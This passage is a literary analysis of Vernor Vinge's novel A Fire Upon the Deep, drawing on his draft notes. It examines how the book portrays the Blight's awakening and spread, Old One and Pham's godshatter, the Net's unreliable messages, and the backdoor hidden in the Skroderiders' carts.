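Then Blueshell corrects her. A few researchers did suspect what was happening and set out to sabotage it. They planned to escape in two ships, at least one of which would carry off some final pieces of the recipe before anyone could build them into the design. They got word to a Skroderider on Straum who served as a secret drop for a news service, and he told Blueshell the story at a beach party. In the prologue, the copies' own plan is also worthless unless they can get word to the outside. Pham starts to say that there must have been backups, but Ravna waves him silent. There were other copies of what the Blight calls the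 poison, but the Blight finds and destroys them.

### Were the researchers careless?

Readers often think the Straumers were careless. matt.sh calls it a "rookie move" to let the archive tell them how to activate it, and suggests that they should have watched more closely what their programs did unattended. Ravna is harsher. When Pham asks how the Straumers were taken in, she blames "Bad luck and criminal incompetence", and her own anger surprises her. She isn't neutral, since Straumli Realm began as a colony of her own civilisation, Sjandra Kei, and she still has feelings about it. A moment later, she tells Pham that he is right and that the Straumers knew the dangers. After hearing Blueshell's story, she decides that they were "at least half-smart".

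The High Lab's researchers took precautions: they worked far from home, started with their own computers, stayed off the Net and kept visitors away. Ravna assumes they spent most of their time watching for signs of deception. When that failed, some of them hid their plans as well as they could and tried to save the children. They froze more than three hundred in light hospital units and got them away from a being that could have stopped them at any time.

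Their gamble wasn't obviously hopeless either. Ravna thinks of the millions of races that have tried advice from the Net and the tens of thousands for which it ended badly, or roughly one in a hundred. The risk must be higher in the Transcend, and civilisations there don't last long, but people keep trying because some succeed. About a third of Applied Theology, the Beyond's study of how to deal with Powers and survive, is about how to get close to the danger without being destroyed.

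Still, several of their mistakes were avoidable. The worst was building the machines. They had come to skim the archive with their own computers, and they could have sold its location once reading further meant following its recipes. Ravna suspects that others had found the same recipe over millions of years and left it alone as a little too risky. The Straumers were also risking other people's lives, since a hostile Power wouldn't stop at the Lab.

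The Lab's staff shouldn't have taken safety advice from the archive, because they were supposed to be checking whether they could trust it. They could also have kept their cameras, mail and ships off the network they were testing. That might have helped, since the Blight took a hundred hours to notice an entry on the staff's oldest network, although the blind spots in its mind may have caused the delay. Bringing children was indefensible. Vinge found it improbable and reminded himself to explain it, perhaps by making the Lab very isolated for a long time. Copying Sjana and Arne looks just as reckless, but the copies were among the Blight's few opponents at the Lab.

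Once the Blight controlled what the staff saw, more care would have made little difference, so it is fair to call the decision to follow the recipes careless, but not how the researchers behaved when they realised what they had done. Johanna overhears Arne, nearly crying, judge himself and his colleagues: "We made a monster, and ran". Sjana answers that they have saved the children and are somehow carrying the answer to the evil they started. She mentions dreams and "the directions we had", so something in the network had probably been guiding them.

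Vinge had trouble with the researchers' motive. In an early draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight to avoid losing a war. When he dropped the war, the researchers' remaining motive was the hope of getting rich, and he didn't want the book to condemn that. "At least the war version was morally improper," he complained in a note. In June 1991 he added that he had toned the motive down, though in a way he himself found mildly repugnant. He evidently didn't intend the disaster as a simple punishment for greed.

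In *The Children of the Sky*, the 2011 sequel, some characters dispute the whole story after the frozen children have woken up on the Tines' world. Green Man Review's *Vernor Vinge's The Children of the Sky* says that many of the children think Ravna is lying when she blames their parents. In *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge*, Letson (2011) describes the Deniers, who can't believe that their parents would foolishly awaken a malign Power. The most extreme decide that the Blight's fleet is coming to rescue them. Their doubts are understandable, because they have only Ravna's word for what happened. But they assume that only fools could have awakened the Blight, and in the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* intelligent people do it.

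### Writing from inside the Blight

The prologue opens with an admission that its subject is hard to describe: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." An omniscient narrator can report any character's thoughts, but only thoughts the author could have. matt.sh reads these lines as Vinge speaking in his own voice. That is plausible, but the narrator uses almost the same phrase again when describing the network, so the lines may be the narrator's.

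At first, Vinge uses the two copies to get around the problem. They know roughly what the Blight is doing, but they used to be human and still talk in short, gloomy sentences that a reader can follow. They experience the Blight only as a shadow passing over the places where they hide, "a god trolling for nuisance wildlife."

Then the narration moves into the Blight's point of view, which Vinge had hoped to avoid. "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" he wrote. He had few alternatives, because the reader needs to know that the Blight has lived before, fears something from the archive, and thinks the danger has gone. The staff don't know all this, and the frigate's crew are dead. In another note, Vinge wished for more first-hand insight into the Lab and listed possible sources, including speculation in a bar, the parents' conversations, Jefri's memories and records on the escape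 ship. He used the first two, but neither the people in the bar nor the parents could have known what the Blight was thinking.

Vinge conveys the Blight's power mostly through time. As it grows, each hour is longer for it than all the time before, and soon each second is. Vinge regarded mere speed as the weak form of superhumanity, but it was the form he could write. Here he uses speed to suggest the strong form, by telling the reader how much happens in ten seconds and leaving out nearly all of the Blight's thoughts.

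After the frigate explodes, the narrator says the Blight feels "things more, and less, than a human might feel", then offers emotions as an approximation ("Try emotions"). The Blight is elated to have survived and horrified at how close it came to dying again. It is frustrated at losing something that might have made it stronger but more likely would have killed it. It becomes suspicious because humans shouldn't have been able to fool it, and it searches itself until it finds relief. Later its mood might pass for triumph, but "Simple hunger might be more accurate."

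The narrator presents these words as approximations, but the feelings aren't very strange. A human general who had nearly lost a war might go through all of them in the same order. Vinge also wrote a colder passage comparing the Blight to a fungus, which exists and spreads without needing emotion. He cut it because Countermeasure looks like a fungus too. The passage would have made the Blight seem less human, but a tense scene about a mind with no fears would have been harder to write.

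Vinge also had to let the Blight make a mistake without making it look stupid. In January 1991 he noted that it mustn't know Countermeasure had escaped, or it would be too well prepared in the Low Beyond. So he gave it blind spots, "carefully installed from the beginning, and not by the humans." The blind spots are convenient for the plot, but they fit the book's rules. Something in the archive had already limited what the Blight could notice, so the humans don't outwit a Power on their own.

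Vinge noted that the laser attack might make readers wonder why the Blight's fleet can't later take over Ravna's ship in the same way, but he decided to leave the issue alone. The back door mostly explains the difference, because the Blight had access to the frigate's code before the frigate took off and never had such access to Ravna's ship.

As matt.sh points out, the novel never returns to the Blight's point of view after the prologue. From then on, the reader learns about it from messages on the Net and from characters who meet it or the people it controls.

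## Old One and Pham Nuwen: a superhuman mind shown through a man

Old One enters the story as a difficult customer of the Vrinimi Organization, the company that runs Relay. Grondr, Ravna's boss there, brings it up because it is using too much of the company's equipment. The name is a joke from his marketing department. In *Chapter 7* of the annotated edition, Grondr explains that Relay has known this Power for eleven years, and that few Powers keep talking to anyone for more than five or ten. He describes it as a variant of something called Type 73, and says that such Powers are rarely malicious and that he knows which civilisation it came from. When Ravna asks whether it could be the Blight in disguise, he says that all the other Powers would have to be fooled too.

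Nobody at Relay can say much more about Old One than that. They don't even know why Powers stop talking. A Power may lose interest, turn into something else or die, and people in the Beyond have a million explanations, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves. Ravna prefers the simplest explanation, that intelligence speeds up change. Animals change only as fast as evolution allows, while species like humans reach the limits of their Zone in a few thousand years. In the Transcend a new mind can develop so fast that it destroys its creators, so Ravna isn't surprised that Powers don't last. A reader of Vinge's draft, identified as hld, asked whether Powers really disappear or only become harder to comprehend, and the novel never settles the question.

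### Applied Theology

The Beyond has an academic subject devoted to the Powers, Applied Theology, with its own courses and doctorates. Its students collect past cases and try to work out which dealings with a Power people are likely to survive, but they don't expect to understand the Powers. Ravna gives Pham a sample in *Chapter 8*, while comparing the Beyond to a deep ocean. She says that people are like dumb animals to the Powers, and that he should think of all the things humans do to animals, "ingenious, sadistic, charitable, genocidal", each with a million variations in the Transcend. She admits the analogy isn't good but calls it "the only safe one".

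In a note beside the chapter, Vinge connected Applied Theology with the words "analogies v simulations" without explaining them. He probably meant that scholars in the Beyond have to reason about Powers by comparison because they can't run a working model of one. They could build such a model only in the Transcend, where the High Lab's staff ran a program that became the Blight. Ravna may therefore mean the word "safe" literally.

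The subject's categories sound more solid than they are. In Chapter 14, a trading union warns the Net about what it calls a Class Two Perversion, a deformed Power that builds structures in the High Beyond to live off. The union says that some of these are "poorly-formed jokes told by Powers no longer on the scene", while others are weapons that new Powers built and never properly disarmed. It estimates that the danger will last about thirteen years. Vinge had no worked-out system behind this. He once reminded himself to devise a consistent set of classes and put Old One in it, then decided he didn't need to. The mixture of types and classes suits the book anyway, because nearly everyone on the Net, including Vrinimi, wrongly puts the Blight in Class Two.

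### The man from the wreck

Vinge wanted a character who could bring the reader closer to Old One than comparisons and case histories could, but his first draft had nobody suitable. He recalled that in that draft Ravna was a secret agent working against Straumli Realm. She escaped to Relay and hired a local humanoid, Yrdnalf Scrubscooey, to help her find the refugees from the High Lab. The Tines' half of the book went smoothly from the start, but the other half was "enormously difficult". He finally judged it "unacceptably weak" and rewrote every scene at Relay.

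Two changes helped Vinge. He made Ravna an employee of Vrinimi, so she could learn about the background through her work. He also replaced Scrubscooey with Pham, which gave him a romance he felt able to write and what he called "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths and what the Powers are like. Pham has spent his life in the Slow Zone and reached the edge of the Depths, and by the end he has part of a Power in his head. He knows so little about the Beyond that other characters must keep explaining it to him.

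This last quality is also useful inside the story. Vinge noted that Pham was a foil for both the author and Old One, "and for almost the same purpose!" Vinge takes Pham to a traders' bar so that Ravna and the Skroderiders will tell him, and therefore the reader, what probably happened at the High Lab. Old One also wants to know about the High Lab, and it learns the same way.

When Ravna first meets Pham, about thirty days after his revival, he seems to be a lucky find. He died violently and froze by accident, and it was a near miracle that a company in the Middle Beyond could revive him. That kind of freezing damages memory, and every few minutes he runs into a gap and has to work around it from something he does remember. He says he was the youngest child of a king on Canberra, a colony world that had fallen back to a medieval way of life, where his aunts and uncles plotted to murder him.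 When he was thirteen, Qeng Ho traders arrived and took him away as a hostage, and within a few weeks he went from medieval prince to starship cabin boy. By his own count he is now sixty-seven.

Ravna is impressed and worried. Pham has already made two jumps that were almost beyond imagining, from castles to starships and then from the Slow Zone to the Beyond. He assumes that a third, to the Transcend, will be like the first two, and is delighted that Vrinimi plans to sell him to Old One. She thinks Old One may instead spread his mind across "a million death cubes" and use it to run simulations of human nature. When jrf asked what a death cube was, Vinge didn't add an explanation.

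Pham isn't naive about people. He realises that his crash course in the Beyond would be a perfect way for Vrinimi to trick him, so he demands access to the library, talks to employees at random and insists on meeting Ravna. But because he is only checking the company, he misses the deception in his own body.

### The Emissary Device

The accounts contain clues to this. Old One has come to Relay for information, yet it sends nearly as much data as it receives, which Ravna finds odd. At that point its traffic takes up almost five per cent of Relay's capacity.

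Then, on the night that Ravna takes Pham out, Old One wants far more of Relay's capacity. The evidence is in a complaint that Relay's main competitor sends to the Net at the end of *Chapter 8*. Vrinimi took one of its great transceivers away from other customers at 27 seconds past midnight, and Ravna and Pham reached the bar just after midnight. It took away a second at 02:50, soon after they left, and two more at 03:12, when they were probably at her apartment, where they spent the night. Old One was using more than sixty per cent of Relay, in both directions. In his notes, Vinge called the incident "Quite possibly the biggest Peep of all time" and worried that the times might be too pointed.

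The joke is easy to miss on a first reading because nobody on the Net knows what the bandwidth was for. It is also a clever way to show a superhuman mind. Vinge can report how much equipment Old One used to attend the evening, and show other people complaining about it, without having to describe what Old One thinks.

The next morning, Grondr calls Ravna in distress. Old One's demands have nearly destroyed the company, which has now restricted Old One to a single transceiver. Grondr has also learned that Pham is Old One's "Emissary Device" and that his memories are apparently fabricated. The news leaves Pham wondering whether he ever lived on Canberra or among the Qeng Ho, and Ravna no longer knows who she spent the night with.

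The reader also can't tell which of Pham's remarks in the bar were his own and which were Old One's. Pham had been considerate and tactful there after a day of insufferable boasting, which Ravna put down to insecurity. Vinge asked in a note whether the change was "too jarring (even though it is explained later)". Old One's presence is probably the explanation. By now the reader knows that Old One can put together a convincing man and thinks the Blight worth investigating, but not what it wants from the investigation.

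Whatever Old One wants, it doesn't share Ravna's concerns. When she asks it, through Pham, to help rescue the children, it refuses and tells her that there are natural limits to the Blight's spread. Over the next few weeks the Blight does slow down, the panic on the Net fades, and Blueshell jokes that the monster is settling into middle age. In June 1991 Vinge wrote that the reason for the slowdown wasn't clear to him, unless the Blight was planning its attack on Old One.

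### Old One's death

Old One gives its fullest account of itself just before it dies. In Chapter 16, Ravna and the Skroderiders are watching the sunset on an artificial beach when Pham walks up and says he owes her an apology. He asks whether she thinks the "big boys" have wars. Ravna doesn't understand what is happening until Blueshell, who has a poor short-term memory, asks who this is. She checks her computer and sees that one customer has seized three transceivers.

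Old One tells her that Powers struggle with one another in more complicated ways than anything in the Beyond, but that they usually gain too much from cooperation to go to war. This is partly why it didn't take the Blight seriously. It also thought the Blight was pitiful, "a wimpy cur that fouls its own den", and couldn't kill another Power in a billion years. Now the Blight is eating it alive. Old One can tell that the Blight isn't a Class Two Perversion, but can only guess that it is "something very old, very big."

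Vinge breaks off Old One's sentences at convenient moments. Old One starts to say how beneficial cooperation normally is, then changes the subject. It says that helping Ravna now will be a measure of something, stops, and offers a substitute: "vengeance is a motive you would understand." It tells her to go to the bottom of the Beyond and get something, but breaks off before naming it. The story gives a good reason for the interruptions, since Old One is fighting for its life thousands of light-years away and has little attention left for speaking through Pham. They also let Vinge avoid finishing sentences that he couldn't have finished.

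All this time, Pham's body is failing. He drools, stumbles and can't keep his eyes on Ravna. When she asks what Old One is doing to him, it answers, "Making room". Then it announces a gift, the best help it has left, and lets go of Pham, who has time to scream once. As Ravna carries him away from the collapsing beach, she feels hollows under his shirt where there should be flesh. In a note, Vinge identified what had been there as receiver equipment and asked himself why Vrinimi had never noticed it.

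Someone who has just learned that a Power can speak through Pham cannot tell which Power is speaking in this scene. The Blight could have killed Old One first and then used Pham to send Ravna on its own errand. Vinge saw this and asked how he could discourage readers from suspecting it. "I want it to really be Old One," he wrote. Ravna uses Old One's last words to persuade the Skroderiders to make the journey. She is right to trust them, but the characters have no decisive evidence at this stage that the words are Old One's.

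### Godshatter

Ravna knows enough Applied Theology to recognise what has happened to Pham. Vinge calls it godshatter, the knowledge and purposes that a dying Power forces into a lesser being. Pham remembers Old One frantically pushing information into him as it died. He knows that the children's ship carries something that can hurt the Blight, and he fears that he will turn into Old One's tool as the godshatter becomes active. Ravna insists that he is human now.

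On the voyage Pham is sometimes himself and sometimes the godshatter. He spends hours at a time staring at the display that tracks the pursuing ships, or going through the library faster than any human could consciously read. He isn't aware of himself while this goes on. Afterwards he can tell Ravna roughly what the godshatter was studying, but not the details. He assures her that nothing has taken him over and smiles weakly, because he knows he would probably say so even if something had.

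Godshatter gives Vinge a superhuman mind that he can keep switching off. When it is working, he can describe Pham only from outside, as a man staring at a screen. When it stops, Pham comes back with some conclusions but no reasoning. One is that a friendly fleet should concentrate on destroying the enemy ships that can also travel fast in the Slow Zone. This advice looks like nonsense until the end, when the remaining enemy ships are stuck thirty light-years away and will need a thousand years to arrive. Vinge could write this without being superhumanly clever because he knew how the story would end, so he could have Pham give good advice and withhold the reason.

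The godshatter is also incomplete. Old One had minutes to pack what it could into one damaged human brain, so Vinge never has to give Pham everything a Power knows. Pham can be frightened, make mistakes and suspect the wrong people, which a reader might not accept from a complete Power.

### The last exchange

In the final crisis, Pham joins himself to Countermeasure, the weapon aboard the children's ship, and for a few minutes the conditions around him approach those of the Transcend. A human character the reader knows well is now thinking at something like a Power's level. Vinge was unsure how to write this, and in a note on Chapter 41 he considered telling the scene from Pham's point of view, "or even [gulp] godshatter point of view." He thought this would help him explain what was happening, but that it had "the usual" weakness of "being inside a 'godly' character". jrf advised him to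 stay with Ravna's point of view.

He did both. For most of the scene, Ravna watches a man with half his hair burned away mutter in a language she doesn't know. The narration moves into Pham's mind only in the last moments, when the narrator says that nobody in the Slow Zone or the Beyond could describe what he experiences. "So try metaphor and simile," the narrator continues. Pham and Old One are standing on a vast, empty beach where the planets and stars are grains of sand. The sea has drawn back and is about to return. The simple image recalls the beach where Old One died.

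Old One is now in the position that humans occupy in Ravna's ocean. Pham tells her that Countermeasure was designed by something beyond the Powers, whose existence Old One had only guessed at. He says Old One's ghost is amused, and that seeing past the Powers was almost worth dying for. The reader learns that a Power can be curious, and that it understands some beings no better than Ravna understands Old One.

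As the sea comes in, the ghost tells Pham that his memories are real. It did build him from several bodies in the wreckage, but it could revive only one mind, with its memories. Canberra, the Qeng Ho and the thousand-year voyage all happened. The ghost had made him doubt them because he was too strong to control otherwise. Pham tries to tell Ravna, but he dies before he can speak.

This changes the meaning of Grondr's earlier announcement that Pham was a fake, which had seemed to expose Old One's trick but in fact helped it along. Old One never meant the people at Relay any harm, and it spent its last minutes helping Ravna. But it lied to Pham about whether he had ever lived, kept up the lie after its own death, and used him until he was no longer useful. The narrator says the confession may be a kindness or the result of Old One's control failing, and that it no longer matters which.

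Vinge had trouble making the confession convincing. He wanted readers to know for certain that Pham's memories were real but couldn't see a plausible way to tell them. jrf asked why Pham couldn't just say so. Vinge's summary of how the godshatter had concealed the truth ends in "mumble mumble hand-waving". He also cut a passage in which Johanna puts Pham's body into frozen sleep, partly because he thought readers were tired of superscience stories in which death is never final.

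The certainty that Pham was a real person became more important when Vinge wrote *A Deepness in the Sky*, his 1999 novel about Pham's earlier life. Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) calls the prequel a tragedy because its readers know things about the universe that its characters don't. That reading would make less sense if Old One had invented Pham.

### How human is Old One?

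Some readers object that Vinge's Powers, including the Blight, seem too human. Old One, for example, sneers at its enemy, apologises to Ravna, talks of revenge and, at the end, is as gentle with Pham as a man petting a loyal dog. The usual reply is that readers meet only the Powers that deal with humans, and those Powers have to behave in ways humans can understand. Most Powers never deal with humans, or stop within a few years. Vinge made a related point in a note to *Chapter 7*, writing that Powers only seem capricious "because of our small interface" with them.

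The reply works well for Old One's manner of speaking. Old One's words reach Ravna through the Net, whose main links carry less data than her wrist computer can handle locally, and then through a human brain. It tells her that it is using Pham's instincts because it is too busy to be charming. It mentions vengeance after giving up on the accurate word and choosing one she will know. The leer and the sarcasm may be no closer to Old One's real thoughts than baby talk is to an adult's.

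The narrow connection to Ravna can't explain Old One's fatal mistake. It died because it looked down on an opponent, as many human generals have done. But the reason it gives is better than its insults. It had seen that Powers gain more by cooperating than by killing one another, and it expected this to continue. Old One was only about eleven years old, and the Blight's archive had been lying in the dark for perhaps five billion years, so even an extremely intelligent being could be wrong about something that had never happened in its lifetime.

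Relying on the reply too much is risky, because it can explain away any human trait in any Power. It also doesn't apply to the prologue, where the narrator reports the Blight's feelings with no human go-between to distort them. The objection is therefore stronger against the Blight's scenes than against Old One's.

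## The Blight's spread through the Beyond and its defeat

After the prologue, the reader sees the Blight mainly through what others do for it. Its full mind can exist only in the Transcend, and whatever it sends into the Beyond has to work through local machines and people. Blueshell is the first to describe this. His ship had stopped at Straum to deliver data and left about eight days after the colony dropped off the Net. His business partners insist they saw no violence, but Blueshell noticed a change in some officers of the Crypto Authority, presumably the people who vouched for Straum's codes. They behaved like parts of a badly adjusted machine, "as if they were somebody's, um, fingers".

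Most people he met seemed normal. At the beach party where he heard about the escape plan, many of the Lesser Skroderiders, who have simpler machinery than he does, hadn't noticed that Straum had lost its independence. The Blight had apparently started with the people in charge of security and left the rest for later.

Closer to the Transcend, the Blight could do more by itself. *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, a message that a company called Sandor Arbitration Intelligence posts to the Net late in the novel, describes the Blight's first year there. Its automatic agents tried to break into nearly every node at the top of the Beyond and left the network hardly more efficient than the networks below. It stole several archives, sent large fleets to look for others that weren't on the Net, and murdered at least three Powers. Software that good doesn't run farther down, so when the Blight first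 tries to stop Ravna's ship, well below Relay, it has to rely on a few Skroderiders with guns and a mine.

### The fall of Relay

The Blight attacks Relay, in the Middle Beyond, with a weapon that needs no intelligence. Over several weeks, a few grams of what Old One calls "replicant disorder" drift in and settle. The disorder begins to multiply just as a fleet reaches Relay's outer defences and the Blight attacks Old One in the Transcend. Old One expects the disorder to destroy all of Relay's automation from the High Beyond and then die out within hours. Old One tells Ravna that she has about a thousand seconds to get away and that she mustn't use antigravity. Relay's greatest weakness is its dependence on antigravity fabric, its most expensive import, to keep the Docks up.

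Old One calls the attack on Relay a diversion from the attack on itself. Vinge took some time to settle on this explanation. According to his notes, the draft reader hld suggested that the Blight might want to destroy the antenna most likely to hear the refugee ship. Vinge rejected the idea because the Blight would already know that it had lost something at the Bottom, and would have time to build a fleet suited to those depths. He needed the Blight to find out late and chase Ravna with whatever ships were nearby.

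Relay's fall also makes the Net worse at discussing the Blight. Before the attack, the newsgroups on the subject carried more than a hundred thousand messages a day, about a tenth of them related to humans. Relay's programs could filter out repetition and some of the nonsense, but the company depended on Ravna for questions about human nature. Afterwards, strangers argue about what humans are while Ravna is on a ship that has to hide the humans aboard.

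### What people on the Net believe

Vinge modelled the Net on Usenet, a system of text discussion groups that was popular when he wrote the book. Regehr pointed out that limited bandwidth and long delays give people in the novel a reason to keep using something so old-fashioned. Each message has a header showing who supposedly sent it, which languages it has passed through, and sometimes information from the receiving station about the sender. Recipients have to use these few details to decide how much to believe.

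The Net still has its uses. Saint Rihndell, a repairman Ravna's crew hire, has been in business for at least forty years, and Blueshell trusts him because traders would warn one another on the Net about a cheat. Vinge asked himself how anyone could believe such warnings on a network famous for lies. He decided that some private newsgroups might check their stories, so people who knew one another could have something close to objective truth. Such checking wouldn't help with news from far away about a species that hardly anyone had met.

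The Blight takes advantage of this by sending out a video from Straumli Realm in which humans speak on its behalf. Nine days after Relay falls, somebody called Twirlip of the Mists asks the Net about it. Twirlip's message has gone through three translations, and Twirlip has seen only an "evocation" of the video, which the receiving computer reconstructs from very little data. These reconstructions can be poor. When Ravna's ship later contacts the survivors' fleet from Sjandra Kei, the senior officers appear as half-cartoon figures in out-of-date clothes because the computer is animating old footage of them.

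The evocation gives Twirlip the idea that humans may have six legs, which Twirlip thinks would explain a great deal. One of the message's keywords is "Hexapodia as the key insight". The ship's software later advises hiding Twirlip's messages. Twirlip is wrong about humans, but the number six fits the Skroderiders, who each travel on a cart with six wheels. On a first reading, Twirlip seems to be a joke about people who join a discussion without knowing anything about it.

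### The destruction of Sjandra Kei

Other people on the Net decide that the Blight spreads through humans, and some suggest that it created them for that purpose. Their evidence is that humans woke the Blight, Straumli Realm was the first civilisation it took, and humans appear in its video. But all of this is because humans happened to run the laboratory, and the Blight would have used whoever was nearest.

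A group calling itself the Alliance for the Defense acts on the theory. According to the header of its messages, it claims to represent five empires and has no record from before the fall of Straumli Realm. On the 158th day after Relay's fall, it announces that it is about to move against the Blight's tools and asks for support services, including free time on the Net. The message, which ends with "Death to vermin", tells anyone living with "the human infestation" to join in or risk destruction.

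Ravna was born at Sjandra Kei, where her parents and sister still live. Pham tries to comfort her by saying that real killers don't usually advertise. Blueshell says that only fools or bluffers would announce an invasion. Ravna agrees that they must be bluffing and reminds herself that people have good reason to call the Net "the Net of a Million Lies." All three treat the Net's bad reputation as a reason to ignore a threat that turns out to be real.

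About a day later, bombs travelling at nearly the speed of light hit Sjandra Kei's main settlements. Ravna later works out that the Alliance must have launched them weeks earlier, so it had already begun the attack when it asked its friends to declare themselves. Sjandra Kei's defenders had flown out to meet the Alliance's warships and couldn't stop the bombs. Calling for help, the survivors report that at least twenty-five billion people are dead and that three billion may still be alive, with enemy ships hunting them. The dead include most of the Dirokimes, a nonhuman species who also lived there. Perhaps only about a thousand of them are left, with the surviving fleet.

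After destroying Sjandra Kei, the Alliance boasts that it has eliminated a third of the Blight's potential for expansion, because Sjandra Kei was one of three systems outside Straumli Realm with large human populations. The Alliance wrongly assumes that the Blight spreads through humans, so the attack has killed billions of people without reducing the Blight's reach.

### The Skroderiders

The news reaches Ravna's crew at Harmonious Repose, an ancient settlement in a star's rings, where they have stopped to repair their drive. There they learn which species the Blight can really take over.

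Skroderiders started out as rooted plantlike creatures in the surf. On their own, they remember only what happens repeatedly, such as waves breaking. More than a billion years ago, someone gave them the skrode, a wheeled cart that lets them move about and supplies a short-term memory. They are one of the few species to have lasted in the Beyond. Nobody, including Blueshell, thinks of the skrode as a machine that might need checking. When his mate, Greenstalk, wanders off in the middle of a difficult sale, Ravna asks whether she has forgotten what she was doing. He says the skrode would never allow it.

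Greenstalk then radios that she has met some wonderful local Riders, who have invited everyone to stay for a day or so. Pham asks whether it is really her and whether she is being forced to speak. Blueshell, who has been with her for two hundred years, assures him that it is her and she is speaking freely. But one of Pham's tiny flying cameras shows her standing in a line of five armed Riders near a mine. They let Blueshell roll past it and wait for Pham. In the fight, Pham kills three of them, and Blueshell kills another by dropping something heavy on it. Greenstalk turns her gun on Blueshell. Pham stops her by destroying her skrode, and she survives.

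Back on the ship, Pham explains what must have happened. The local Riders converted Greenstalk almost instantly, which would be possible only if someone had prepared her for it. Pham concludes that an earlier Blight designed the skrodes and the Riders billions of years ago so that it could use them later. Every Rider in the Beyond may therefore be one of its agents without knowing it. Blueshell is terrified and furious, but Ravna sees that Pham is right.

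According to the wiki TV Tropes, the Blight controls a Rider's body through the skrode while the Rider stays conscious. Greenstalk is the only Rider who gets free, and after a long silence she breaks down screaming. The crew suspect that people in the regions the Blight has conquered may be living the same way.

This makes Twirlip's question seem much less silly. The answer did involve six limbs, although Twirlip was asking about the wrong species. Vinge had also shown readers the truth much earlier, when Blueshell described the officials on Straum. Blueshell could see that someone was controlling them, but he had no reason to suspect his own cart.

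Pham wants to warn everyone over the Net that the Blight can take over Riders at any moment. Ravna refuses because she knows people would kill Riders in response. The Alliance has just killed twenty-five billion people over a similar story about humans, which was false. This one is true, but billions of Riders live across the Beyond, and most have done nothing wrong. Keeping quiet is dangerous too, since people will go on trusting them. In a note, Vinge wondered whether a warning would make any difference, since one more accusation might only add to the noise on the Net, especially from a ship that was by then infamous.

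Pham then wants to kill Blueshell and Greenstalk, but he backs down when Ravna tells him she has rigged the ship to kill him if he touches them. He later learns that she was bluffing.

For the rest of the voyage, Pham keeps Blueshell away from the controls, even though he has good evidence that Blueshell is loyal. If the Blight had controlled either Rider at Relay, it would have known about the Tines' world from the beginning. At Harmonious Repose, Blueshell knew about Pham's cameras and didn't tell the ambushers. But the Blight could still take over a loyal Blueshell later. Greenstalk tells Ravna that Blueshell worries about this too, and fears that the flaw may be in his body as well as in the skrode. The Blight's fleet sends the ship thirty messages in the format that Riders use for maintaining skrodes. Pham orders the ship to reject them unread, then worries that it may not have done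 so, because Riders designed the ship too.

Pham's precautions almost kill everyone. He locks the command deck, writes his own security programs and sets up automatic guns outside the workshop. Blueshell warns that the ship's software is already unreliable so far down and that these changes will make it crash. Three weeks later, the software crashes. The guns melt the workshop doors shut, a fire destroys Pham's armour, and the ship loses half its water, while many of the status displays still show green. Blueshell talks Pham through the procedure that stops the fire from spreading. Afterwards, Pham admits that he had to balance the risks and got it wrong, and he relies on Blueshell a little more.

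Vinge also used the fire to get rid of Pham's armour and the ship's advanced equipment, which would have made the last part of the book too easy. He was pleased to remove both at once and called the scene "sort of a reverse deus ex machina". The scene also shows that Pham couldn't make the ship safe just by removing the person he distrusted. Blueshell later dies rescuing Jefri.

### A good guess from Sandor

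Sandor posts its message eight days after the destruction of Sjandra Kei. It collects news along routes that share no stations, so it can tell when someone has altered a report on the way. It admits that this doesn't protect it from reports that were false to begin with.

Sandor has noticed that the Blight suddenly stopped searching the High Beyond a little over half an hour before Ravna's ship escaped from Harmonious Repose, and that a silent fleet began to gather within six hours of the escape. He rightly concludes that the ship is not working for the Blight but has, or is going to, something the Blight badly wants. The reader knows that during that half-hour the Blight took over Greenstalk, who knew where the ship was going.

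Sandor then asks why, if the Blight can take over the whole top of the Beyond for good, it hasn't done so before. Sandor guesses that an earlier Blight had "its own peculiar natural enemy". In this account, someone destroyed every known copy of the Blight's recipe and spread a defence program as widely as possible in case other copies survived. One copy of the defence reached the archive where the Blight's recipe lay and did nothing, because the Blight wasn't running. When the people of Straumli Realm started the Blight, they also started its enemy, which escaped to the Bottom.

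This is close to the truth, and Sandor reaches it by thinking about computer viruses. But Countermeasure's builder made it to work at the Bottom, while Sandor takes the retreat there as a sign of weakness and says that the sacrifice has now been wasted. The most informed people on the Net have correctly identified the weapon but assume that it has lost.

Vinge used the post to explain things his main characters could not know. One was the poor performance of the Blight's fleet, which he feared would look like incompetence. Sandor explains that the Blight hastily assembled the fleet from ships unsuited to the depths. In April 1991, Vinge decided that posters on the Net should be right about most of the facts about Countermeasure, except its connection with the storms along the Zone boundary. In the printed novel, Twirlip does suggest that connection, but in another message with "hexapodia"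 among its key phrases, which hardly anyone is likely to take seriously.

Vinge can use the Net to give a correct explanation of a superhuman being without letting anyone be sure it is correct, because it appears among many wrong ones.

### How Countermeasure works

Countermeasure starts as a kind of mould on the inner walls of the refugee ship. It is a machine from the Transcend that can operate in the lower Zones because it isn't conscious, but it can't do what its makers intended without guidance. Pham realises that Countermeasure caused the recent disturbances in the Zone boundary, including the surge that left Ravna's ship in the Slow Zone, when it tried to act without this guidance. The godshatter in his head can direct it, so he sits inside it and lets it grow into his chest.

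The Blight's fleet is less than forty-five hours away when Countermeasure takes power from the local sun, which dims until a Tine gunner can look straight at it and the stars come out in the afternoon. Countermeasure uses the energy to pull the boundary of the Slow Zone inward, which briefly brings conditions around Pham close to those of the Transcend.

This looks like a disaster to Ravna, because better conditions also mean faster ships. The enemy's speed jumps to twenty light-years an hour, then twenty-five, then thirty. Soon the enemy ships are thirty light-years away but only five minutes from arriving. That is 360 light-years an hour, about seven times the speed at which her own ship left Relay.

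Pham compares the change to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Now that the conditions are good enough, Countermeasure can get a response from something very far away, though he doesn't know what. It may be signaling beings beyond the Powers, or it may work more like an insect bite that provokes a much larger reaction. Then the boundary rushes outward past the fleet. The enemy is stranded because the survivors of Sjandra Kei had followed the godshatter's advice about which ships to destroy.

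The survivors' help depended on luck. Blueshell's unsaleable cargo, which nobody at Relay would trust him with, included a third of a one-time pad from Sjandra Kei. Sjandra Kei's fleet had kept its own copy, even though its rules required it to ignore messages in a compromised code. Pham and Ravna used the pad to speak to the fleet without the enemy listening in.

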